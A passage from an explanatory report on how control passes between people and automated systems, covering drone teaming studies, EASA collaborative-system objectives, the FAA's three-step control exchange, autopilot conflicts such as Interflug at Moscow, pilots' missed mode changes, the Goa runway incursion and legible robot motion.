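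Consent and veto had similar averages, but Rebensky and colleagues found that people left more of the drones' labelling mistakes uncorrected under veto than under any other arrangement. The veto software moved each label straight to a tab marked "solved", which gave busy users little encouragement to check it again. EASA asks that systems at its cooperative level give feedback in time for the user to double-check or veto a decision. On this evidence, people catch fewer errors when they can veto a decision than when they are asked to consent to it.

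There were too few wrong routes to support a firm conclusion, but two people chose the wrong road under veto even though it produced accurate maps. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that drones could display a confidence level for each label, so that people know which ones to review. This might fix the problem with veto, provided the confidence levels are lower for wrong labels.

### Teaching people about the machine

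A shared model also requires the person to understand the machine. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of building this understanding in 60 participants, nearly all of them regular video game players. Each participant flew one simulated aircraft while a rule-based agent flew another. Together they had to identify targets and then the weapons that hostile targets carried. Identifying a weapon required flying within its range, so it made sense to give that task to the agent, whose aircraft could withstand more damage.

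Before four rounds of four minutes each, 20 participants read a six-page document on how the agent made decisions and what it was good at. Another 20 practised with the agent for one round. The remaining 20 learned only how to command it. Average scores were almost identical, at 1,287 with the document, 1,295 with practice and 1,275 with neither.

The groups played differently at first. Those who had read the document or practised were quicker to send the agent after weapons, while the unprepared group moved towards this strategy in later rounds. Their similar scores over four short rounds are therefore only mildly reassuring. A rescue operator may not get three practice rounds with a new drone before an important mission, so the early differences are more relevant to real work than the final averages.

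The two kinds of preparation seemed to teach different things. People who had practised were best at predicting whether the agent would detour to nearby targets on its way to a new area (90 percent correct, against 80 for the readers and 75 for the unprepared). But only 47 percent of them correctly predicted whether it would choose a single near target or a distant cluster, compared with 60 percent of the readers. These differences are only suggestive, because they come from a three-question quiz on which the groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. In interviews, participants most often valued knowing how the agent made decisions, followed by knowing its strengths and weaknesses relative to their own.

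Reading also had drawbacks. Many readers gave the agent all the dangerous work, which protected their own aircraft but made it impossible to finish early and earn the time bonus. They were also more reluctant to let the agent set its own priorities, whereas people who had practised had already tried this when nothing was at stake. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free experimentation. That would probably not have been enough for seven participants, who steered the agent from waypoint to waypoint, neglected their own aircraft and in some cases failed the round.

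Preparation also goes out of date. CSIRO's *Human robot alignment* (2026) summarizes an argument by Dana Kulić and colleagues that human–robot teams depend on a shared, current understanding of capabilities, the task, roles and timing. A robot's capabilities can vary greatly with its surroundings. An operator who learned how the search drone performs over open scree no longer has an accurate model of it once it reaches the trees.

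### Better models or more messages

A robot with a better model of its partner usually communicates differently too, so it is hard to tell whether the model or the communication helps. Unhelkar, Li and Shah's message-planning robot, for instance, did better than the rule-following one but also spoke more often. The proactive robots on the spaceship said more and also started more work.

More communication does not guarantee better teamwork. In a virtual search-and-rescue task built in Minecraft, a person played a remote robot that sometimes departed from the plan. Some participants had training that encouraged them to ask the robot for explanations. Their teams communicated more than teams whose robot explained every departure automatically, but neither performance nor shared awareness of the situation improved. Together with the weak results for advice and for the active robots, this counts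 against the idea that extra messages explain all the gains.

Shared models have not been shown to explain these results, because researchers have rarely measured how closely the two models match. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) attributes this gap partly to the difficulty of defining an AI's mental model, and partly to the methods for eliciting and measuring a model that it shares with a person. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) found it unclear how such models form and how to quantify them.

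Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, propose a framework that looks for four types of discrepancy in a team's dialogue, and they examine whether the mismatches it detects predict later ones. Usually, experts review a team's exchanges afterwards, which is too late to help the team. If the framework works in real time, a robot could catch a misunderstanding in time to correct it. However, dialogue gives little warning of a mismatch that neither party mentions, and the worst failures in a search may come from such mismatches.

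A cleaner experiment would compare two robots that send the same number of messages at the same times. One would choose the content from its estimate of what the person already knew, and the other would follow a set list. If the first robot's team did better, the improvement could be attributed to its model of the person. None of the trials described here made this comparison.

The trials also covered a narrower range of conditions than most real missions do. The spaceship, the convoy routes and the target hunt were all simulations, and the drone missions lasted four or five minutes. Nobody took over halfway from a tired colleague or lost the radio link, and nobody would have died if a task had been missed. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier review of 76 studies of human–autonomy teams, which found that most of that work was also confined to laboratories. The trials are good evidence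 that the division of work and the timing of offers affect how people perform, but poor evidence of how often a shared model would prevent a serious failure in real use.

### What EASA asks of a collaborative system

Regulators have begun to turn the shared model into design objectives anyway. EASA's 2024 guidance sets design objectives for collaborative systems, four of which cover the shared model and the allocation of work.

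| Objective | The system should be able to | What EASA expects of the designer |
|---|---|---|
| HF-01 | Build its own representation of the situation | Give it the relevant data for every allocation of tasks it may work under, over a long enough period, and the computing power to process the data in time |
| HF-02 | Reinforce the user's situation awareness | Select information to suit the phase of the operation, the user's requests and the user's current tasks |
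| HF-03 | Support shared situation awareness | Make sure the shared picture reflects the user's, and let the system revise its own picture at the user's request |
| HF-09 | Change the allocation of tasks, or accept a change to it | Provide for allocation that responds to the situation, for tailoring by the operating organization, and for adjustments in real time |

EASA calls the machine's equivalent of situation awareness "situation representation", to avoid personifying the machine. The term covers the environment, the system and the user, with enough processing to project their state into the near future. Objective HF-01 therefore calls for a model of the partner as well as of the task. Under objective HF-02, the machine is expected to monitor far more than a person can absorb, so it should pass on only what is relevant, much as Tambe's helicopters assessed each message before sending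 it.

HF-03 is harder to apply. An operator might tell the drone that strip 12 is clear, because the map shows it as covered, when the hiker is lying there. If the drone simply revised its record to match, both would be wrong. A safer drone would store the operator's statement beside the camera's evidence and point out the conflict. Other objectives in the same guidance support this approach, since they require the system to argue for a better strategy and to act on the user's refusal. But HF-03 on its own favors agreement, even when both models are wrong.

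Airline policy currently defines what the flying pilot and the monitoring pilot each do. Under HF-09, EASA expects developers to define the roles and tasks of a collaborative AI system while they are building it. The system must then be able to adjust that allocation during the flight.

This guidance is not yet binding on designers. EASA published it to anticipate later requirements and to serve as a basis for formal rules, and described it as neither definitive nor detailed. The next draft, Proposed Issue 03, keeps the distinction between cooperation and collaboration that these objectives are based on.

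HF-09 says that both parties should stay in the loop when the allocation changes, but it does not specify how either can tell that a change has taken effect. EASA's objectives for spoken language require the system to acknowledge the user's intent, but they apply only where the user speaks to the system. They would not cover a pilot who reassigns a task by pressing a button and looks away before the system has accepted it.

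## The handover signal as offer, acceptance and confirmation

Flight instructors have long had to deal with transfers that only one party thinks have happened. In a training aircraft with two sets of controls, either person can fly at any moment, and each may assume that the other is doing so. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), confusion of this sort has led to numerous accidents. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) strongly recommends an exchange in three steps:

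1. The instructor says, "You have the flight controls."
2. The student answers immediately, "I have the flight controls."
3. The instructor repeats, "You have the flight controls."

A student returning control uses the same procedure and keeps flying until the instructor says "I have the flight controls." The FAA also recommends looking to see that the other person has the controls, and going over the procedure before take-off. Its *Aviation Instructor's Handbook* later repeats this advice almost word for word.

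Each step prevents a different mistake. The offer prevents the instructor from letting go without the student knowing. The acceptance prevents the instructor from letting go when the student, busy with a map, didn't hear the offer. If engine noise drowns out the acceptance, the student hears no confirmation and knows that the instructor may still be flying. The confirmation step also lets the instructor correct a student who misheard some other remark as an offer and answered "I have the flight controls."

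The visual check shows whether the student has taken the controls, since a student can say the right phrase without touching them. An operator taking over the search drone could make a similar check by nudging the stick and watching the aircraft tilt.

The FAA calls the exchange a proven procedure but gives no accident figures for pilots who use it or for those who do not, so the case for it is mostly based on reasoning.

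### Displays, alarms and guesses

The phrase "You have the flight controls" identifies the new holder, is addressed to that person and calls for a reply. Other signals in a cockpit or on a tablet usually lack at least one of these features.

A status display shows the current condition whether or not anyone reads it. The headset display proposed in *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (Grubert, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) would show who is in charge of a robot, but it could not confirm that this person had looked at it. Grubert and colleagues treat explicit handover as an additional function. In one of their examples, an experienced worker passes a single step of a job to a trainee but keeps the right to approve or interrupt it.

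An alarm draws attention to a danger but often does not indicate who should deal with it. If a drone operator's tablet sounds a low-battery alarm, the operator still has to work out whether the drone is already flying home or waiting for someone to steer it.

A machine can also infer a person's intention from what they do. Gaze, head position and hand movements provide clues, but Grubert and colleagues warn against treating them as reliable measurements of what someone wants. They describe a robot that helps nurses lift a patient's leg and has to distinguish a command from a nurse's explanation to a trainee, which may use the same words. A guess is enough to justify an offer. If the operator reaches for the stick, the drone could ask whether they want control. Completing the transfer based on that guess alone is much riskier, because the operator may only be moving the tablet out of the rain.

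### The exchange as a state machine

Engineers can write the exchange as a finite state machine, a model with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the table, A holds the task at the start and B is the intended receiver.

| State | How it begins | Who keeps the task going | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held by A | The starting point | A | A makes an offer |
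| Offered | A says "you have it" | A | B accepts, B refuses, or the time limit passes |
| Accepted | B says "I have it" | B, with A ready to step in | A confirms, or B asks again |
| Held by B | A confirms | B | B can make an offer in turn |
| Refused | B says no | A | The task is still held by A |
| Timed out | B does not answer | A | A repeats the offer or starts a fallback |

Someone keeps doing the task in every state of the handover. The FAA's three steps don't include a response for refusal or silence, but its rule that the pilot keeps flying until the other person says they have control handles both cases, because control stays with the first pilot.

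The drone's hand-back in the dense forest left the search with no holder. Under these rules, its message would only have moved the search to "offered", and the drone would have remained the holder, repeating the offer until the operator accepted or refused. It could not have searched under the trees in the meantime, but it could have kept the unflown strips on its list and shown the operator that the search had stopped.

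The mistakes that people missed under the veto arrangement suggest that silence should not count as acceptance. Someone who doesn't reply may agree, or may be too busy to answer. The time limit for a reply depends on how long A can safely carry on, so an instructor can wait much longer than a drone with four minutes of battery.

People often skip steps, and the resulting error depends on which one they skip.

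| What they leave out | What A may believe | What B may believe | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offer, when A just lets go | B has it | A has it | Nobody acts |
| The offer, when B just takes over | A has it | B has it | Both act |
| The acceptance | B has it | A has it, because B missed the offer | Nobody acts |
| The confirmation | A has it, because A missed the acceptance | B has it | Both act |
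| The visual check | B has it | B has it | Nobody acts, because B's controls do not respond |

The confirmation is the easiest step to give up, provided that B can tell in some other way that A has let go. A student may feel the other pilot's pressure leave the controls, for instance. The acceptance is the one to protect, because without it A may abandon a task that nobody else has picked up. (Over a poor radio link, even the full exchange leaves one party unsure whether its last message arrived.)

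The FAA's procedure lets both people hold the controls at once to avoid leaving them unattended. This is sensible if the overlap is short and both people notice it, but on an airliner conflicting commands can go unnoticed until the aircraft is nearly out of control.

### Pilots against autopilot at Moscow

On February 11, 1991, an Airbus A310 of the German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow on autopilot when air traffic control ordered a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a page of lessons from a later accident, the crew selected the autopilot's go-around mode at about 1,275 feet, and the autopilot raised the nose. The pilot thought the climb was too steep and pushed the control column forward.

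Two surfaces on the tail then worked against each other. The control column moves the elevator, a hinged flap at the back of the tail. The autopilot can also tilt the whole stabilizer, the larger surface the elevator is attached to. As the pilot pushed the elevator to 14 degrees nose-down, the autopilot moved the stabilizer to 12 degrees nose-up to keep the aircraft on its planned climb.

Near 1,500 feet the autopilot changed mode, and the continuing pressure on the column disconnected it. The stabilizer stayed where it was, and the engines were producing high thrust. The nose rose to about 88 degrees, the speed fell to 30 knots, and the aircraft stalled at around 4,300 feet. It dived and climbed steeply again several times, reaching as high as 11,755 feet, before the crew regained control. The FAA counts four cycles, while French and US accident investigators mention three. Everyone on board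 survived.

| Moment | Elevator | Stabilizer | What the crew seem to have believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew select go-around mode | Autopilot | Autopilot | The autopilot is flying |
| The pilot pushes the column | Pilot | Autopilot, in the opposite direction | They are not resisting the autopilot |
| The autopilot disconnects | Pilot | Nobody | The autopilot is still engaged |

Control changed hands twice without an exchange between the crew and the autopilot, and each time a different error followed. When the pilot pushed the column, the pilot and the autopilot were both acting on the aircraft. The NTSB (1994), the US accident investigation board, concluded that the crew apparently did not realize they were resisting the autopilot. When the autopilot disconnected, the pilots had control of the whole aircraft but thought the autopilot was still engaged, so nobody was managing the stabilizer.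 Any warning that came with the disconnection did not correct this belief, and the autopilot could disconnect without the pilots' acceptance.

The pilot's push failed as a handover signal because its meaning depended on altitude and mode. Above 1,500 feet, according to the operating manual the NTSB examined for the closely related A300, a force of about 33 pounds on the column disconnected the autopilot. Below that height, in landing or go-around mode, no amount of force disconnected it, and the autopilot moved the stabilizer against the pilot. The FAA explains that the designers wanted pilots to be able to override a misbehaving autopilot and assumed they would not keep pushing for long. The crew also had little chance of hearing the conflict, because the stabilizer made a warning sound when a pilot trimmed it with the control wheel switches but not when the autopilot moved it.

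The NTSB recommended that the autopilot disconnect after a specified input from the pilot, at any altitude and in any mode, and that the crew get an alert whenever the stabilizer moves. France's Bureau Enquetes-Accidents grouped the Moscow event with six others between 1989 and 1994 in which pilots worked against automatic systems, often without knowing it. In January 1995 it recommended studying how to keep the pilot's priority in such conflicts by disconnecting the automation, giving the crew a clear message, or both.

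The Moscow incident supports both. Disconnecting the autopilot as soon as the pilot pushed would have left the stabilizer near its normal position. But a disconnection that the crew do not notice leads to the second error. According to the Bureau Enquetes-Accidents, a crew approaching Helsinki in 1989 failed to notice that their autopilot had disconnected. A message is also needed because the person applying force to the controls is not always entitled to take over. Near Novokuznetsk in 1994, a captain let his son sit in the pilot's seat and move the wheel, which overrode the autopilot. The pilots at first misunderstood why the aircraft was rolling, and all 75 people on board died.

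Better training might also have prevented the Moscow incident, since a pilot who knew the rule about 1,500 feet could have switched off the autopilot first. But training relies on the crew remembering an exception during an unexpected climb. Airbus also changed the software, issuing a modification for the A300-600 in June 1993 that let a firm push disconnect the autopilot in both modes above 400 feet. It only recommended the change, and China Airlines put it off. In April 1994 one of the airline's A300s crashed at Nagoya after a similar conflict, killing 264 people. French and US regulators made a modification compulsory later that year.

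### Control points and a record of the transfer

"You have the flight controls" works between two people because both know what the controls include. At Moscow, the pilot had control of the elevator but not the stabilizer, a difference the phrase would have hidden. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification for people who design and use AI systems, has since provided more exact terms.

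The basic unit is a control point, a part of a system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch or a software function. A controller is an authorized person or other external agent. ISO/IEC defines a transfer of control as a change of controller, and divides it into two complementary parts:

- engagement, in which a controller takes over a set of control points;
- disengagement, in which a controller releases a set of control points.

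This makes the order of the two parts a design decision. There is a gap in control if the old controller disengages before the new one engages, and an overlap if the new one engages first, as under the FAA's rule. Listing the control points would also have shown that the Interflug pilot had taken control of only one of the two surfaces that mattered. In go-around mode the autopilot blocked the usual trim switches, so the pilot could not use them to take over the stabilizer.

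ISO/IEC notes that a transfer of control does not require the new controller to use the control points. An operator who takes over a drone and lets it hover still has control of it. This matters when designing a handover signal, because a lack of movement does not show whether a transfer has failed.

The specification also covers the time, energy and other resources a transfer uses, and uncertainty on either side during it. It is weaker than the FAA on confirmation, because its definition of engagement allows for confirmation but doesn't require it. A designer could therefore use ISO/IEC's terms correctly and still build a machine that gives up control without receiving confirmation.

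A record can help to close this gap. The one that *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for, with its four items about each change of authority, might look like this when the drone hands back the slope:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who held the search | The drone until 15:42:10, then the operator |
| When authority changed | 15:42:10, which was 25 seconds after the offer |
| What information supported the change | The drone had flown 14 of 20 strips, but trees hid the last three |
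| Whether the recipient took control | The operator pressed "accept" and moved the stick four seconds later |

The drone could complete the third entry alone, but the last one needs evidence from the operator, so a designer who has to fill it in must give the operator some way to accept. The survey also recommends synchronized timestamps in operational logs. If the tablet's clock were 30 seconds behind the drone's, nobody could tell afterwards whether the operator had accepted before the time limit. A log read after the flight would not have helped the Interflug crew, however. To prevent an accident, the machine has to check whether the acceptance is missing during the transfer.

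### What requirements for robots leave out

Written requirements give some idea of how often designers are told to build these signals. For *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, from NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester, collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and research papers and sorted them into 21 categories. They then tried the categories on another 448 requirements from 19 other sources, covering fields from aviation to health care.

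| Subject of the requirement | First collection (361) | Second collection (448) |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a person's decisions | 49 | 22 |
| Notice of mode changes | 10 | 6 |
| Division of responsibility | 13 | 16 |
| Information the robot gets from people | 5 | 14 |
| Authorizing a start or restart | 4 | 3 |
| Recovery from failure | 11 | 1 |
| Override and shut-down | 11 | 4 |

Notice of mode changes and division of responsibility together make up about 6 percent of the first collection and 5 percent of the second. None of the six requirements about mode changes in the second collection came from aviation, health care or emergency response. Only two of the 19 sources dealt with aviation, so this is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

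Mavridou and colleagues give an example requirement for mode changes in which the machine must notify the operator when the mode of a safety-critical operation changes. In their example for responsibility, the machine must indicate whether the person or the system should perform an operation at a given time. A machine could meet both requirements without finding out whether the operator had understood. In explaining the responsibility category, they go further and call for defined procedures that specify the system's state before and after each change between robotic and human control.

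Five specialists reviewed the categories: two academics, two people from large robotics companies and one from a space agency. They found much less detail about what a robot should know about its human partner than about what it should report to that person. A robot that cannot tell whether the operator is busy has little basis for timing an offer. The specialists also questioned the assumption that control flows mainly from person to robot, because a robot sometimes has to guide people or briefly overrule them. In discussing these interviews, Mavridou and colleagues acknowledge that their categories do not fully cover the need to anticipate a change of authority.

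They regard the thin coverage of failure, restart and handover in the second collection as a real gap in specifications. They are probably right, but the counts are only a rough guide, because one well-written requirement can be more useful than ten vague ones and some handover requirements were counted in other categories. They also excluded sources that dealt only with shared goals or joint intentions in software teams, so the collections omit much of the theory that explains why partners have a duty to inform each other.

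### When there is no time for three steps

A serious objection to requiring every step every time is that a formal exchange takes several seconds, and some dangers leave less time than that. For example, if a student pilot pulls the nose up too far just above the runway, the instructor cannot wait for an acceptance.

The FAA says flight instructors should always guard the controls and, when necessary, take them and calmly announce, "I have the flight controls." The student should then let go. The FAA warns that anxious students can be extremely strong, and that an instructor gains nothing by fighting one for control. It expects students to give up control more promptly when told to if they have practised the full exchange from the start of their training.

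This short form drops the offer and does not wait for an acceptance, but it is still a signal. It works because the instructor and student have discussed the procedure on the ground, and the student knows that the instructor may take over at any time. The instructor can make the announcement in about a second, while already moving the controls. The objection therefore justifies acting before the exchange is complete, but not acting silently. Silence can waste more time than it saves. In the events it reviewed, the Bureau Enquêtes-Accidents found that crews who did not understand what the automation was doing lost time analyzing the situation, and sometimes analyzed it wrongly.

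At Moscow, the pilot's push resembled an instructor's emergency takeover, but below 1,500 feet the autopilot's software had no rule for treating it as one. A shortened handover has to be built into the machine as well as taught to the person.

Machines also need a short form of the handover exchange for urgent hazards. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves fast hazards, such as collisions and loss of balance, to automatic protection because people react too slowly. The search drone should swerve around a cable first and tell the operator immediately afterwards. Once the danger has passed, there is usually time for the full exchange. According to the survey, normal operation should resume only after the problem is resolved and someone has renewed the machine's authority. Under one industrial requirement in the collection by Mavridou and colleagues, a robot may resume autonomous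 work after a detected failure only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the space it shares with people. Pressing the restart button both accepts the restart and shows that the person who pressed it is out of the robot's reach.

The short form suits a receiver who is ready and chooses when to take over. It is much less suitable when a machine gives up control to people who are not expecting it, because they need more time. This happened in 2009, when the autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected over the Atlantic.

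## Signals that are missed or misunderstood

People need time to act on a signal, but first they have to notice and understand it. The three-step exchange between pilots catches many failures to do so because each person has to answer the other. Many machine signals don't require an answer, so nobody finds out that someone missed or misunderstood one until something goes wrong.

When the drone hands back its search, the message on the tablet can fail in three ways:

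- The operator misses it, because it appears while they are talking on the radio.
- The operator misreads it. They see "search paused" and think the drone is waiting for a gust to pass, when it has stopped for good.
- The operator misattributes it. They understand that somebody must take over, but think the message is for a colleague with a second tablet, or that it concerns the footbridge photographs and not the search.

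A louder tone would help with a missed message but not with the other two failures, so a designer needs to know which one is happening. Airline cockpits provide the best evidence, because researchers have tracked where pilots look when the automation changes what it is doing.

### Pilots and the mode display

A typical airliner has about 25 autopilot and engine modes. A strip of text at the top of the main flight display shows which ones are active, and a green box appears briefly around any that change. In a 2007 study, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tested how well pilots monitor this text.

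*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a simulator study of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines. Each flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter acting as the second pilot. The team tracked the pilots' eye movements and planted a series of events. Three times, the display showed a mode that made no sense at that point in the flight, although the aircraft flew on as before.

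*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that pilots spent only 2.5 percent of their time looking at the mode text. Their glances at it lasted 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.6 seconds for the other instruments on the same display. Between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at each of the three false modes, and the rest missed it. Almost all of those who looked misread it, since only one pilot, on one occasion, realized that the mode was wrong.

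This result is less damning than it sounds, because the false modes had no effect on the aircraft and a pilot who checked the speed and altitude would have found nothing wrong. Another planted event did affect the aircraft. The pilots had to enter a new cruising altitude, which put the autopilot into a mode that would keep the aircraft level when it was time to descend. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Nine others looked at the wrong mode but did nothing about it, and the other seven apparently never looked. Many of the pilots were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend.

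Mumaw and Billman leave open whether those nine did not notice which mode was active or did not know what it would do. A clearer display might help with the first problem, but the second calls for better training or a simpler autopilot.

A 2006 study by Björklund and colleagues gives the best count of missed mode changes. Twelve professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a simulator with Boeing 737 displays, and the modes changed 418 times in all.

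| When the pilot looked at the new mode | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| Within 10 seconds | 47% |
| After 10 to 20 seconds | 13% |
| Never | About 40% |

Pilots were no better at checking their own changes than the automation's. The flying pilot looked at 56 percent of changes and the monitoring pilot at 65 percent, so the 40 percent miss rate is probably an average for individual pilots. If the two pilots' lapses were unrelated, both pilots would miss the same change about 15 percent of the time (0.44 × 0.35). The true figure is probably higher, because the same events tend to keep both pilots busy.

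*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of mode changes despite the green box. It also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed well off their intended path.

Pilots also miss mode changes in real flights. In 2007 a Boeing 737 was turning to a new heading on autopilot when it hit the wake of another aircraft. The autopilot switched from following the selected heading to control wheel steering, a mode in which it follows the pilot's movements of the wheel. In effect, this handed control of the heading back to the crew. Neither pilot noticed, and they were about 70 degrees off course by the time an air traffic controller corrected them.

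### Making a change easier to see and understand

To make the signal more conspicuous, the FAA recommends adding a feature such as a flashing box for around ten seconds when a mode becomes active. But the mode text is still some distance from the speed and altitude figures that pilots look at most.

*Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2020) describes a display that puts the signal where pilots already look, by drawing a green border around the speed, altitude or heading figure when the automation is controlling it. Twenty participants, with 40 to 11,000 hours of flying experience, watched a simulated landing approach on both this display and the normal one. They called out an average of 4.8 mode changes with the borders and 3.5 without, and rated the task as less mentally demanding with the borders.

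That is a worthwhile gain from a simple change, but the test was easy. The participants knew to look for mode changes and were watching a recording rather than flying. They also had to report only that the text had changed, not what the change meant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the borders reduce missed signals, but it provides little evidence about misread ones.

Plainer wording may help with signals that are misunderstood. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing proposal for a new autopilot interface with just seven modes, whose labels, such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN", would describe what the aircraft is doing. Pilots would no longer have to remember the rules behind each mode name. By the same logic, the search drone's tablet should show "not searching: waiting for you" instead of "search paused".

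A NASA report from December 2020 concludes that telling pilots to stay vigilant will not work. It cites research in which performance on a monitoring task declined within 15 minutes, even without interruptions, and it recommends training pilots in what to check and when. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009) combined 35 simulator studies of rare events, such as another aircraft straying onto the runway. Whether pilots expected the event and where it appeared both had large effects on how often they missed it. The effect of expectation is a reason to brief a drone operator before take-off on likely hand-backs.

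### Free speech and fixed phrases

People can hear speech without looking at a display, and it can state a purpose that a mode label leaves out. But it can also fail in new ways, two of which EASA distinguishes. In a misunderstanding, the listener misses some of the literal meaning, perhaps because the radio cut out. In a misinterpretation, the listener fills in something the speaker left unsaid, but not as the speaker intended.

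Four of EASA's design objectives deal with these errors in systems that use natural spoken language.

| Objective | What the system should be able to do | How the drone might do it |
|---|---|---|
| HF-10 | Process what the user says and acknowledge the user's intention | Reply "Searching the north slope next" |
| HF-11 | Notify users that they may have misunderstood | Point out that the operator's reply does not fit the message |
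| HF-12 | Identify a possible misinterpretation from the user's replies or actions | Detect that the operator has given nearly the same order three times |
| HF-13 | Resolve a confirmed error | Repeat the part that went wrong, ask a question or show the area on the map |

EASA warns that misinterpretation can arise when the system is dealing with one issue while the user is thinking about another. Suppose the operator is looking at a picture of the mountain hut and says "leave it" while the drone is circling a heat source. The drone flies away from the heat source. It recognized the words correctly but applied them to the heat source instead of the hut.

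A procedural language restricts the vocabulary and fixes the word order, as in radio calls between pilots and controllers. Each message specifies a parameter, the value to give it and how to acknowledge the message. According to EASA, this leaves less room for interpretation and makes errors easier to spot. But users have to remember the commands and syntax, and the rigid form is poorly suited to anything that depends on context. EASA therefore wants the syntax to be easy to learn and apply.

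There is a strong case for using fixed phrases in handovers, because there are only a few to memorize and a mistake about who holds a task can be serious. Free-form speech is better for the discussion around a handover, such as why the trees are spoiling the images. The two can also be combined. The operator could say "have another go at that bit by the stream", and the drone could answer in a fixed form, "Search: strips 10 to 12. Confirm?" Modern language models make free-form speech easier to use because they can cope with almost any phrasing, but they can still fill in missing details wrongly. The fixed reply gives the operator a chance to catch the error before the drone acts on it.

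The timing matters because some signs that EASA lists under HF-12, such as a user correcting an earlier action, appear only after somebody has acted on the wrong meaning. That delay is tolerable for a photograph of a hut, but not for an aircraft about to enter a runway.

### "Expect backtrack" at Goa

On April 3, 2026, an Air India Express Boeing 737 with 171 people on board taxied onto the runway at Goa's Dabolim airport while a Navy fighter jet was taking off. Nobody was hurt. ETV Bharat's *AI Express Flight Crew's Lapse Probably Led To Runway Incursion* (2026) describes the final report by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB).

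At Dabolim, a civilian ground controller directs aircraft on the taxiways, and the Indian Navy runs the tower. The ground controller told the crew to stop at the holding point, short of the runway, and to contact the Navy from there. The controller also told them to "expect backtrack". To backtrack is to taxi along the runway, against the direction of take-off, to reach the starting point. The captain took the phrase as permission to enter the runway and backtrack.

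Both parties were human, so the incident shows nothing about how well machines use language. It is a hard case because these were professionals who used a restricted radio language every day, and every safeguard between them failed:

- The captain misread advance notice of a clearance as the clearance itself.
- The crew entered the runway on the strength of a call from the ground controller, without first speaking to the Navy.
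- The captain read back the instruction to hold incorrectly, and the controller did not correct it.
- The other pilot, a trainee, was checking take-off figures and missed radio calls. He also relied heavily on the captain, who was his instructor, and did not challenge him.

The AAIB attributed the incident to the crew's failure to follow the instruction to hold and to the misinterpreted phrase. It treated the uncorrected readback as a contributory factor. The crew had an explicit instruction to stop, so the wording was not solely to blame, but it is the easiest part to fix. The AAIB recommended that controllers use standard phrases and that the airports authority review "expect backtrack". It also asked the Navy to consider a standard procedure for moving aircraft from the ground controller's frequency to the tower's.

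A message about a future transfer is risky if it contains the same words as the message that makes the transfer. A busy operator could easily hear "expect hand-back" as "hand-back". It would be safer for a drone to announce, "Drone still searching. You may need to take over in four minutes." The current holder is named first, so an operator who catches only half the message will still know who has the task.

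The uncorrected readback also shows that repeating a message to acknowledge it exposes an error only if the sender compares the reply with the original. Software could do this reliably for fixed phrases, and might do it better than a tired controller. Free speech would be harder to check because a correct reply can take many forms.

### Movement as a signal

People can also infer something about what a robot is going to do from its movements. In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished between predictable and legible motion, a distinction many later papers have adopted. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, usually the shortest or most efficient path. Motion is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

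A robot's most efficient path can leave people unsure where it is going. Suppose a robot is carrying a radio to one of two rescuers who are standing close together. A straight path is efficient, but for most of the way it could lead to either of them. A path that swings out to one side early is longer, but soon makes it clear who will get the radio.

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual formula for legibility:

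Legibility = ∫ P(g\* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

Here g\* is the true goal, P is the probability that an observer assigns to it after seeing the path so far, and f(t) is a weight that is larger near the start. Both integrals run over the whole movement, and the result is an average of P weighted toward the start. The following example uses invented numbers for a four-second movement.

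| Second | Weight | Belief in the right rescuer, straight path | Belief in the right rescuer, curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Legibility | | 0.59 | 0.85 |

Both paths end at the same person, but the curved one scores higher because the other rescuer finds out sooner that the radio is not for them.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) summarizes earlier trials in which legible motion conveyed a robot's intent better and could also make people feel safer and more comfortable. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) reports that people moving around a robot had less planning to do when its motion indicated its goal. The survey also mentions a flying robot that followed curves designed to signal where it was going, a method a search drone could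 copy.

Legibility depends on who is watching and from where. A sideways swing that is obvious from the front may be invisible to someone standing in line with it. *SLOT-V* (2022) points out that engineers have mostly written models of the observer by hand, and proposes learning them from data. In *Legibot* (2024), a service robot delivers items to one person among several. Its planner treats everyone nearby as both a possible recipient and an observer, and accounts for where they are standing and which way they are facing. The aim is to prevent misattribution, where the wrong person reaches for the item or the right one does not realize it is for them. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) also plans for several observers at once.

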